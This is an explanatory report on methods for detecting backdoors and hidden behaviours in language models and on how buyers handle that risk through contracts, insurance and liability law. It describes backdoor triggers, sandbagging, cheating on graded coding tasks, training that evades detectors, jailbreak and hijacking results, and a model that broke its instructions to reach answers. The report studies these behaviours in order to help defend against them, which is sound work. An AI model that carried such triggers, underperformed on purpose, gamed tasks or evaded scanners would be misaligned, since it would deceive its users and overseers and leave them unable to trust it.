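Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The largest model in the study had 14 billion weights, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on context instead of a fixed phrase. They expect that an attacker who knew about the scanner could make a backdoor harder for it to find.

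Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor. If every backdoor were of the kind used in the main test, a clean scan would lower that chance to about 0.6%. If only half were of that kind, and the scanner missed all the others, a clean scan would lower it only to 2.9%.

### Comparing the suspect with a trusted model

Haselhorst and colleagues, at the University of Bonn, checked whether one of their own backdoored models would leak its training data in the way the scanner requires. They let the model write freely 512 times, and only one output related to the backdoor. They did not run the full scanner, but its second step looks for recurring strings, so a single relevant output would probably not have been enough.

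Their models may be harder for the scanner because the triggers are not fixed phrases. One model answers by quoting Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when the user sounds obsessed with the series, but not when the user only mentions Harry Potter. A user can express that obsession in many ways, so the poisoned examples need not share a string.

The Bonn method avoids the problem by comparing the suspect model with a trusted one. The inspector records the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real conversations, then fine-tunes the trusted model until its activity closely matches. Because ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The two models' activity should still match on new prompts, except where the suspect model does something that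 the training prompts did not cover.

To measure the disagreement, the researchers treat each model's activity at a given layer as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. If θ is the angle between the two arrows at one layer, the score for a prompt is the sum over all layers of

1 − cos θ

A layer adds 0 if the arrows point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different subject, and ranked the groups by how much they stood out from ordinary prompts.

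For the Voldemort model, the group of general questions about Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above the average, although none of those questions triggered the backdoor. A group about obsession with other fictional series also stood out. An inspector who saw both groups near the top of the ranking could make a good guess at the trigger. Another model gave slanted political answers only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Its highest-ranking groups included ones about social policy and claiming official authority, so the ranking revealed both parts of the trigger.

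The researchers summarised each ranking with a number that reaches 1 when the relevant groups are all at the top. These are the results for the angle-based score:

| Hidden behaviour | Models | Ranking score | Average for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 8 | 0.40-0.85 | 0.17-0.31 |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
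| Censorship of Chinese political topics, Qwen2.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censorship of Chinese political topics, DeepSeek | 1 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The sandbagging model answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The inspector does not need the password because the ordinary multiple-choice group stood out by more than 12 standard deviations. A blue team with this result for Cedar or Oak would at least have known which tests to examine.

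However, it would not have proved that the model was sandbagging. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that the coding model's fine-tuning consisted almost entirely of graded tasks, so the method may have detected that training rather than a tendency to cheat. The same could be true of the multiple-choice result.

The censorship results were much weaker. A variant of the score that also counts the size of the difference did better on Qwen2.5, at 0.54, but no better on DeepSeek. In the same comparison on Llama 2, a US model used as a control, the China-related group scored below the average. This suggests that the Qwen2.5 result comes from that model's own later training, but not that anyone censored it deliberately.

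The method has trouble with arbitrary triggers because no ordinary prompt resembles a random string. Two of the eight backdoored models comply with any harmful request that ends with a secret string. The ranking could not identify the string, but it put requests about terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft near the top, which was a strong hint that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals. In milder cases, such a pattern can be innocent, since two developers may train their models to refuse different things.

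All 12 models in the table had a backdoor. A scan of a model without one would still rank some groups of prompts at the top, and an inspector would have to decide whether they meant anything. The researchers also wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, which probably made the search easier than it would be with prompts from another source. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and they warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

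An attacker might try to hide the difference during training. When the researchers simulated this on the Voldemort model, the backdoor then worked on fewer than half of the prompts that should have triggered it. That is a good sign, but they tested only one kind of evasion on one backdoor.

An inspector also needs a trusted model to start from. It must be free of the same backdoor, but it need not be a direct ancestor of the suspect model. If the same poisoned web pages had affected both models, they might respond to the trigger in the same way, and the comparison could miss the backdoor.

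### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that, unlike the previous two, does not run the suspect model. It subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned one, which leaves only what the fine-tuning changed, and then calculates how strongly those changes affect each token in the vocabulary. If someone has trained the model to respond to a particular word, the changes should affect that word unusually strongly.

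The raw ranking is almost useless, because fine-tuning a given model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the purpose. Two unrelated clean versions of one model had rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures the same effect in a handful of clean fine-tuned versions and calculates

*z* = (*σ* − *μ*) / *s*

where *σ* is the effect on a token in the suspect, and *μ* and *s* are the average and standard deviation for that token among the clean versions. The token with the highest *z* is the method's answer, after it discards punctuation and very short fragments.

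Khilar settled on the method before testing it on 14 new backdoors in two small models. Each time, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An inspector could then try likely phrases containing that word.

Knowing the trigger word helps because ordinary retraining may not remove a backdoor. In an earlier set of Khilar's models, the backdoor still worked 99% of the time after another round of fine-tuning on clean data. Deleting the recovered token from prompts before they reached the model reduced the backdoors' success rate from 100% to an average of 5% across six backdoors. A buyer has more need to detect a backdoor than sandbagging, which training can remove even if nobody has detected it.

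The method does not yet suit the models most buyers want. The 14 backdoors were in models with about 360 million weights, and all made the model agree with a user's wrong answers to questions about capital cities. Khilar cites another method for reading weights whose detection was perfect in models with 1.5 billion weights but only slightly better than guessing at 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme, also concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models.

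An attacker who knows the formula can defeat it. Khilar trained eight models to evade the method, and the top token was not part of the trigger in any of them, though the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each network, so a longer list of candidates might have included it. Nobody has measured how many harmless words such a list would contain for a clean model.

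The inspector needs the original model as well as the clean fine-tuned versions. Like the introspection adapter, the method therefore suits a well-known open-weight model that someone has adapted, not one the seller trained from scratch.

Searching for the trigger from a known behaviour has not solved the problem either. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector already knew what the backdoor did and wanted to find what set it off. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

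### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may fix some of these weaknesses, but there is a mathematical limit on what any scanner can do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can give certain models backdoors that no efficient test will detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

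"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but this will not reveal the backdoor because those applications won't contain the secret changes by chance.

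One of their two main results applies when a bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The company can then add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models disagree. The proof assumes that nobody can feasibly forge digital signatures.

The other result applies even if the bank has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two kinds of network, both far simpler than a language model. It depends on two mathematical problems being too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. One concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other involves finding a hidden pattern in random data. Cryptographers have studied such problems for years and widely believe they are hard, but nobody has proved it.

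Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the second result to a large class of networks in which information flows in one direction through many layers. The backdoored and honest versions of these networks are so similar statistically that no test could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. Whoever holds the secret can find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. This is a real weakness, but it differs from a backdoor in which a phrase makes a chatbot write insecure code.

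None of this shows that any model on sale has such a backdoor. Scanners can still be useful, because many attackers will use cruder methods. The backdoors in the 36 models that Microsoft's scanner found came from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning probably could not produce an undetectable backdoor.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more precise reason to think that poisoning has limits. To plant a backdoor with poisoned data, an attacker has to use labeled examples to teach the model a rule for which inputs are triggers. If training on 1,000 examples can teach the model this rule, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail too.

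Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the backdoor and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was as hard as a known cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

This should reassure a buyer less than it may seem to, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an inspector with a suspect model usually has none. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only reconstruction. The proof does mean that an outsider who can only add poisoned pages to the training data cannot use cryptography to protect a backdoor in this way.

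The argument does not cover an attacker who controls the training, as the seller of a model often does. An inspection may therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a backdoor that a stranger planted through the web, but it cannot rule out one planted by a skilled and dishonest seller. Land is different because a laboratory with a sample of a solvent can detect it, even if the seller hid the drum under concrete.

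A buyer who fears that kind of seller could try to verify the training instead of the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways for a trainer to prove that it followed an agreed procedure honestly, including in its random choices. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. The approach suits a customer who only rents computing power and can specify the whole procedure. It is much harder to apply when the customer is paying for the trainer's expertise, as the buyer of an AI company or a finished model usually is.

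## What buyers of AI companies and models check today

When one company buys another for its AI models, the buyer's lawyers mostly ask where the training data came from and who owns the result. The buyer could also search the models for backdoors or hidden abilities, but none of three law-firm guides to AI deals recommends doing so.

### Three recent deals

In September 2026 Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, agreed terms with its German competitor Aleph Alpha. The companies call the deal a merger, but *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026), an article from the news site BetaKit, cites a source who says Cohere is the buyer. The combined company could be worth about $20 billion. The companies had announced their plan five months earlier, and regulators still had to approve the deal, so there was time for a long inspection. One of Aleph Alpha's founders is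 to become chief research officer of the combined company, so Cohere's staff can keep asking him about the models.

BetaKit's article covers the offices, senior jobs and funding. It does not mention tests of either company's models, but that is weak evidence that nobody ran any. Buyers rarely publish their due diligence, the investigation they make before a deal, and confidentiality agreements usually forbid them to.

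The models being sold can vary a lot. Also in September 2026, the chip designer AMD bought World Labs, which builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes. An investigator that works by conversation, like the one in AuditBench, would be of little use on these models because they produce scenes instead of text.

In 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. It also hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, but took no stake in the company. A few days later another AI company, Cognition, agreed to buy what was left of Windsurf. By then, some of the people best placed to answer Cognition's questions about Windsurf's models worked for Google. A land buyer would have a similar problem if its inspector needed to interview the former plant manager and he had joined a competitor.

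### What law firms tell buyers to check

The three guides come from firms that advise on such deals. Lawyers at Quarles & Brady wrote *AI's Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* (2026) for Bloomberg Government. The others are the June 2026 article by Katten's lawyers and Reed Smith's *AI deals, no illusions*, which covers warning signs for buyers and company boards.

| What the buyer should examine | Quarles & Brady | Katten | Reed Smith |
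|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the training data, and the right to use it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licences for outside models and software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance with AI and privacy law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation | Training logs, model descriptions | Model documentation | Data inventory, records of consent, bias tests |
| Performance or safety | Compliance with risk frameworks | Accuracy, made-up answers, robustness | Bias, simulated attacks, safety cases |
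| Backdoors and other hidden behaviours | No | No | No |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as hacking | No | No | No |

The Quarles & Brady lawyers mainly recommend audits of datasets, licences and paperwork, although their article has "Model Testing" in its title. They report that some buyers now negotiate "technical walk rights", which let them abandon a deal if an audit cannot verify the model's origins. Buyers also increasingly demand a "pedigree log" of every dataset and all fine-tuning. If the seller can't produce a verifiable history, the buyer may treat the model as defective from the start.

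A pedigree log would also help someone looking for hidden behaviours. It could show that a company trained its model on pages from the open web, where anyone can plant poisoned text, or on the outputs of an earlier model with a known fault. But a lawyer reading the log checks whether the company had permission to use each dataset, and a licensed dataset can still contain 250 poisoned documents.

Reed Smith's lawyers come closest to recommending a safety inspection. They tell buyers to evaluate the company's safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its use), its red teams (people who attack the system to find weaknesses), and its fail-safes for high-stakes uses. A buyer who followed this advice would learn what the seller had tested, but not what faults the seller's staff had missed. OpenAI's staff, for example, missed such a fault in the flattering version of GPT-4o.

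The same lawyers suggest leaving code scans, privacy audits and security testing until after the sale, to be done within 60-90 days of closing. A land buyer who waited until after closing to assess the site would have no Superfund defence.

Three guides are a small sample, and lawyers wrote all of them. A large AI company buying a smaller one has its own engineers, who may well run safety tests that no law firm suggested. Smaller buyers, such as a hospital group or an investment fund, are more likely to depend on checklists like these.

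### Whether the copyright settlement changed the questions

Land buyers began to inspect routinely after the law made them liable for contamination. If liability has the same effect in AI deals, buyers should have started asking more about training data after someone had to pay a large sum over it.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. The judge accepted that training a model on books could be fair use, which needs no permission, but did not accept that the company could keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled in 2025 for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

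According to the Quarles & Brady lawyers, the settlement prompted more developers and users of models to ask whether their training data was lawful. Before that, they write, developers thought missing out on data was a greater risk than a lawsuit. The lawyers advise buyers to look for material from "shadow libraries" (collections of pirated books) and for libraries that a company plans to keep forever. Because almost exactly these facts made trouble for Anthropic, the advice is better evidence for the hypothesis than a general rise in concern about data would be.

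Buyers can also use the settlement to estimate a company's liability for pirated books. If an audit finds 10,000 of them in the company's files, the settlement's rate implies a cost of $30 million. Buyers can't make the same estimate for a backdoor because there is no comparable case to take a rate from.

The evidence is limited, though, because the lawyers describe what they have noticed among clients and give no figures. New laws, including the EU's AI Act and statutes in California, Colorado, Texas and Utah, were also pushing buyers to ask about training data at about the same time. Lawyers would probably write about legal liability whatever buyers were worried about. A good test would compare the questions buyers asked before and after the settlement, but nobody seems to have published one.

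Liability also doesn't explain everything in the guides. Reed Smith's lawyers recommend looking at safety cases and red teams without citing any settlement over an unsafe model. But they limit this advice to high-stakes uses, where an injured person would be most likely to sue, and in the same passage they tell buyers to check what insurance is available for harm caused by AI. The hypothesis probably holds as a rough rule. If it does, buyers will start asking about hidden behaviours soon after a buyer has had to pay because of one.

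### How the contract divides the risk

The contract can make the seller pay for problems that the buyer couldn't check for before the sale. A warranty is a statement of fact by the seller, for example that the company had the right to use its training data. If the statement is false, the buyer can claim damages. An indemnity is a promise to repay a specified loss. The seller may have spent the money by the time a problem appears, so the parties often put part of the price in escrow, an account that a third party controls. Or they postpone part of the payment until the model has met agreed technical targets.

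Katten's lawyers advise against relying on general technology warranties. They would narrow a promise that a system is accurate or reliable by specifying the datasets, benchmarks, testing period and acceptable error rate. They would also exclude customer misuse and changes made after closing.

Writing benchmarks into the warranty makes an ordinary performance claim much easier to prove, but it does little for a buyer worried about a backdoor. A backdoored model can score well on every benchmark in the contract, so the warranty would still be true. If the buyer has fine-tuned the model since the sale, the seller can also argue that the fine-tuning caused the problem. A test report from before the closing would help settle that argument, which is a reason to test even if the buyer intends to go ahead whatever the results.

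The buyer could ask the seller to warrant that the model has no backdoor, but sellers will often agree only to say that they know of none. That would not cover a backdoor that a stranger planted through a web page without the seller's knowledge.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a buyer pays $100 million for an AI company and obtains an unqualified warranty that its model has no backdoor. The parties put $10 million in escrow for 18 months, and the buyer can recover nothing else for a false warranty. The seller also gives a five-year indemnity of up to $40 million for copyright claims.

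| Problem | When it appears | Loss | Seller pays | Buyer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim over 10,000 pirated books | After 24 months | $30 million | $30 million | Nothing |
| Backdoor | After 12 months | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Backdoor | After 24 months | $30 million | Nothing | $30 million |

The copyright claim costs the buyer nothing because the parties anticipated it and estimated its size. The backdoor costs the buyer more the longer it stays hidden, and an attacker who planted one would have no reason to use it within 18 months.

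The Quarles & Brady lawyers doubt that money is an adequate remedy. If a court orders the company to stop using its model or destroy it, the buyer loses what it bought, and retraining a model from scratch may be commercially unrealistic. They recommend making verification a condition of closing, so the buyer can still back out. Katten's lawyers add that the buyer should have a right to refuse changes to the model between signing and closing.

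### Insurance exclusions

Many buyers also take out warranty and indemnity insurance, which pays if a seller's warranty proves false. Katten's lawyers report that insurers are still working out how to price AI risks and which ones to exclude. The lawyers say exclusions could cover infringing training data, liability under data protection law, and models that fail to perform. Underwriters may ask about the origin of the data, cybersecurity and the model's performance before offering a policy.

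This kind of policy also normally excludes problems the buyer already knew about. A buyer who tests a model, finds a backdoor and completes the purchase anyway would have to bear the risk or negotiate a lower price. Before 2002, a land buyer whose inspector found contamination was in a similar position because they could not claim the innocent-landowner defence. But insurers also tend to exclude subjects the buyer has not investigated. If underwriters began to refuse cover for hidden behaviours without a test report, they could make model inspections routine, as banks did with Phase I assessments.

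A company's general liability policy, by contrast, covers injuries and other harm to outsiders. Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording for the insurance industry, wrote a set of standard exclusions for generative AI that became available to US insurers in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. Insurers don't have to use these exclusions, so two companies with the same model may have quite different cover.

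Several of a buyer's protections can fail together. Suppose a model acquired two years ago defames thousands of people in response to a trigger. The escrow money has gone back to the seller, the warranty policy excludes failures of the model, and the buyer's general policy gained the new exclusion when the buyer renewed it after the sale. The buyer would have to pay any damages itself. A buyer can at least read the exclusions before closing, which is cheaper than any of the tests.

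### Models with no seller to question

A company that downloads an open-weight model has none of these contractual protections. Standard open-source licences generally offer the material "as is", without warranties, and a developer who isn't paid has little reason to offer more.

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation focused on where the models came from, how developers trained them and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The committees' examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

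Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that it could switch away from most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Both companies told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them.

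Cursor's customers didn't know what its main model was built on. Anysphere had built that model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the base model. A business that bought Cursor subscriptions, or an investor thinking of buying Anysphere, could have tested Composer 2 without knowing who made the base model. Several of the detection methods described earlier need the original model for comparison, so an inspector who doesn't know the base model can't use them.

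In the House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) report, the chairmen warn that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose its origin. They propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product, and a standard for recording where models come from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists these among 12 recommendations. Other recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and have the government evaluate them systematically.

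A bill of materials would be a bit like the street directories that revealed the dry cleaner. An inspector could learn from it that a product contains a Qwen model, then look up that model's known faults. It would not identify a fault that nobody had found yet. The chairmen are also mostly concerned about national security and dependence on China, but an American or European model could have a backdoor too.

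The committees reviewed the companies' internal evaluation records, so the companies had done some testing of their own. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert interviewed by Smalley, thinks companies choosing a model by price will "ignore security and safety issues". That may be too harsh on firms that at least had an approval process, but a company gets no legal credit for thoroughly inspecting a free model it downloads.

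### What the US government has tested

Someone who downloads a well-known Chinese model can often read a government assessment of it for free. CAISI has published most of them. (The newest notices from NIST, its parent agency, call the centre CAISSI.)

| Model | What the testers examined | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Ability, cost, security, censorship | The most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models |
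| Kimi K2 Thinking | Ability, censorship, adoption | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less in English, Spanish and Arabic |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Ability and cost | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Ability, security, safeguards | None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hacking ability | Completed 17 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack, on average |

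The DeepSeek assessment compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI tested jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the model does not refuse it, and hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow such hidden instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did.

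These numbers would be useful to a company choosing a model for customer support, because customers can type whatever they like, but they go out of date quickly. Ten months later, CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 through emails, calendar entries and documents, and no public attack worked. A program that searched for new attacks eventually succeeded, but it needed more attempts than with other open-weight models.

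The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrates why a buyer should not rely on the seller's tests. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, kept some of them private, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Choosing favourable benchmarks would be enough to produce such a gap, even if every score DeepSeek published was accurate.

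CAISI tested Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps on average, and the best US models completed 28.5. On the exploit-building test, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had reported a score of 21% for GLM-5.2 earlier that month, so a buyer should not read much into a difference of a few points between two models.

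The institutes published these results on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so a company could read the findings before downloading the model. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security in August 2026, recalled that CAISI tested an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months.

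By September CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 and judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards 64-100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but the weights are public, so others can repeat the tests. Removing the safeguards is also cheap. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's summary of the House report, gives an estimated cost of $4,400 for cutting the refusal rate from about 95% to 3-6%.

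### Whether anyone looked for hidden behaviours

The government's July 2025 AI plan called for CAISI to evaluate foreign models for "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The GLM-5.2 assessment lists every benchmark CAISI used, and none tests for backdoors. The V4 Pro assessment covers only ability and cost, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking. CAISI's announcement of the DeepSeek results doesn't mention a search for backdoors either. The government may have searched for them privately, since the plan has CAISI work with national security agencies, but a private result doesn't help someone deciding whether to download the model.

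The tests would also have trouble detecting sandbagging, where a model hides an ability. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with the developer's recommended settings and did not test any version with the built-in refusals removed. There is no sign that GLM-5.2 was sandbagging, but a model like Cedar could have received a misleadingly low score.

CAISI's censorship tests came closest to a search for hidden behaviours. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored in Chinese as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English. An American company that tested the model only in English could have missed the censorship and then used the model to serve Chinese-speaking customers. CAISI found the pattern because it suspected political censorship and tried several languages.

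Similar comparisons can reveal behaviour that matters more to a business. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When the client was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. The difference could be an accident of training, and the result doesn't show that anyone planted it. The finding also concerns a coding model, not the customer-support models Airbnb uses.

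A tester would need a lot of code to notice a difference of this size. If 30% of the programs the model writes for other clients are hackable, the figure for the defence contractor would be 35.7%, and the tester would need about 1,060 programs from each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The tester would also have to think of changing the client's name, and a defence contractor that tested the model only on its own projects would have nothing to compare the results with.

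Private testers have also found faults in these models. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, found that GLM-5.3 sometimes broke its instructions to reach a correct answer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

The House chairmen say in one of their findings that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The government has begun to arrange tests before some of its own purchases. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI models during procurement.

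## Who is liable for a model's hidden defects, and what an inspection could earn

Under current US law, the buyer of a model often has to pay for the harm it causes, but usually because the buyer runs the model rather than because the buyer owns it.

Suppose a start-up sells pharmacies a model that answers questions about doses. The model has a hidden defect that makes it recommend twice the safe dose if a question mentions a particular brand. A patient falls ill because of this in March, a software company takes over the model in June, and a second patient falls ill in October.

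### What the buyer inherits

Who is liable to the March patient depends on the form of the deal. If the software company buys the start-up's shares, the start-up still exists and still owes damages. The buyer does not normally owe them, but it has paid for a company worth less than it thought. If the two companies merge, the surviving company owes the damages.

If the buyer takes only the assets, the debt usually stays with the start-up. US courts traditionally make four exceptions, under a doctrine called successor liability. The buyer pays if it agreed to take on the debt, if the deal is in effect a merger, if the buyer is the old company under a new name, or if the sale was meant to cheat creditors. A licence combined with hiring the staff could raise the same questions if it leaves an empty company behind.

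California and a few other states go further. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man who fell from a defective ladder sued the company that had bought the ladder maker's factory, inventory and brand name, because the original maker had dissolved. California's Supreme Court held the buyer liable for a ladder it had not made, partly because it was still selling the same line of ladders and benefiting from the old firm's reputation. If a court treated the pharmacy model as a product, a buyer who kept selling it under its old name after the start-up dissolved would be in a similar position.

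The October patient can sue the software company for the company's own conduct, whatever the purchase contract says about old debts. A company that had downloaded the model for free could be sued in the same way. In California, a law called AB 316 bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the law covers companies that modify or use AI as well as developers, but defendants can still argue that they took ordinary care.

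### A defect that reasonable testing could not find

To win a negligence claim, the October patient has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the illness. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. If there was a 1% chance of a defect that would cause $20 million of harm, a test that catches half of such defects would have prevented $100,000 of expected harm. If the test cost $50,000, skipping it looks careless. If no available test could have caught the defect, a claim based on the failure to test should not succeed.

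The company would have a weak defence if it argued that hardly any buyers run such tests. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The patient may have more trouble proving what a better test would have found, because the developer and the buyer hold the evidence. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a "malfunction doctrine" to help. A case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it, or if it clearly fell short of the safety people could expect. The company would then want to show the jury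 how it had tested the model, so an inspection report would become more valuable.

Product liability can make a seller pay without proof of carelessness, depending on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect affects every copy, and in many states the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable risk. The third type is a failure to warn of a foreseeable risk.

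A backdoor that a stranger planted through a web page departs from what the developer intended, so a lawyer could call it a manufacturing defect. Liability then wouldn't depend on whether a test could have found it. But every copy of the model contains the backdoor, which makes it look more like a design defect.

The patient must first persuade the court that a model is a product. Courts are unsure whether it is, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed, as the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes, but the court did not rule that the developer was liable.

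The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would settle the question by classing AI systems as products. Bexis (2025), a blogger on drug and device law, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which would remove the argument about the backdoor. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), companies that deploy a model could be liable for misusing it or modifying it without authorisation. They could ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent. A buyer who wanted that protection would have to check the seller's finances as well as the model.

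### When a buyer becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is roughly the company that develops it and places it on the market under its own name. Providers must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for the modification's computing power at one-third of what was used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for the most powerful models and one-third of 10²³ for others. For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

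Harmful changes can fall far below this threshold. AuditBench planted a hidden behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by fine-tuning it on 40,000 documents. If each document had 1,000 tokens, that is 40 million tokens, compared with about 15 trillion in the original training. Because the model was the same size in both cases, the fine-tuning would have taken roughly 0.0003% of the original computing power.

When a buyer acquires a company's shares, the company remains the provider and keeps the same duties. A buyer that acquires the company's assets and puts the model on the market under its own name probably becomes the provider, even if it does not change the model. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it lightly does not become its provider, but can have separate duties if they build it into a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants.

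Unlike these duties, the EU's new Product Liability Directive entitles an injured person to compensation. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. It treats software as a product, except for free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Someone who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. Whether a modification is substantial depends mostly on risk, so light fine-tuning that creates a new hazard could count even if it uses far less than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

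A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence depends on the best available knowledge, not on what the company knew. Each published scanner could therefore narrow the defence, because a company could no longer call a backdoor undiscoverable if Microsoft's method would have found it.

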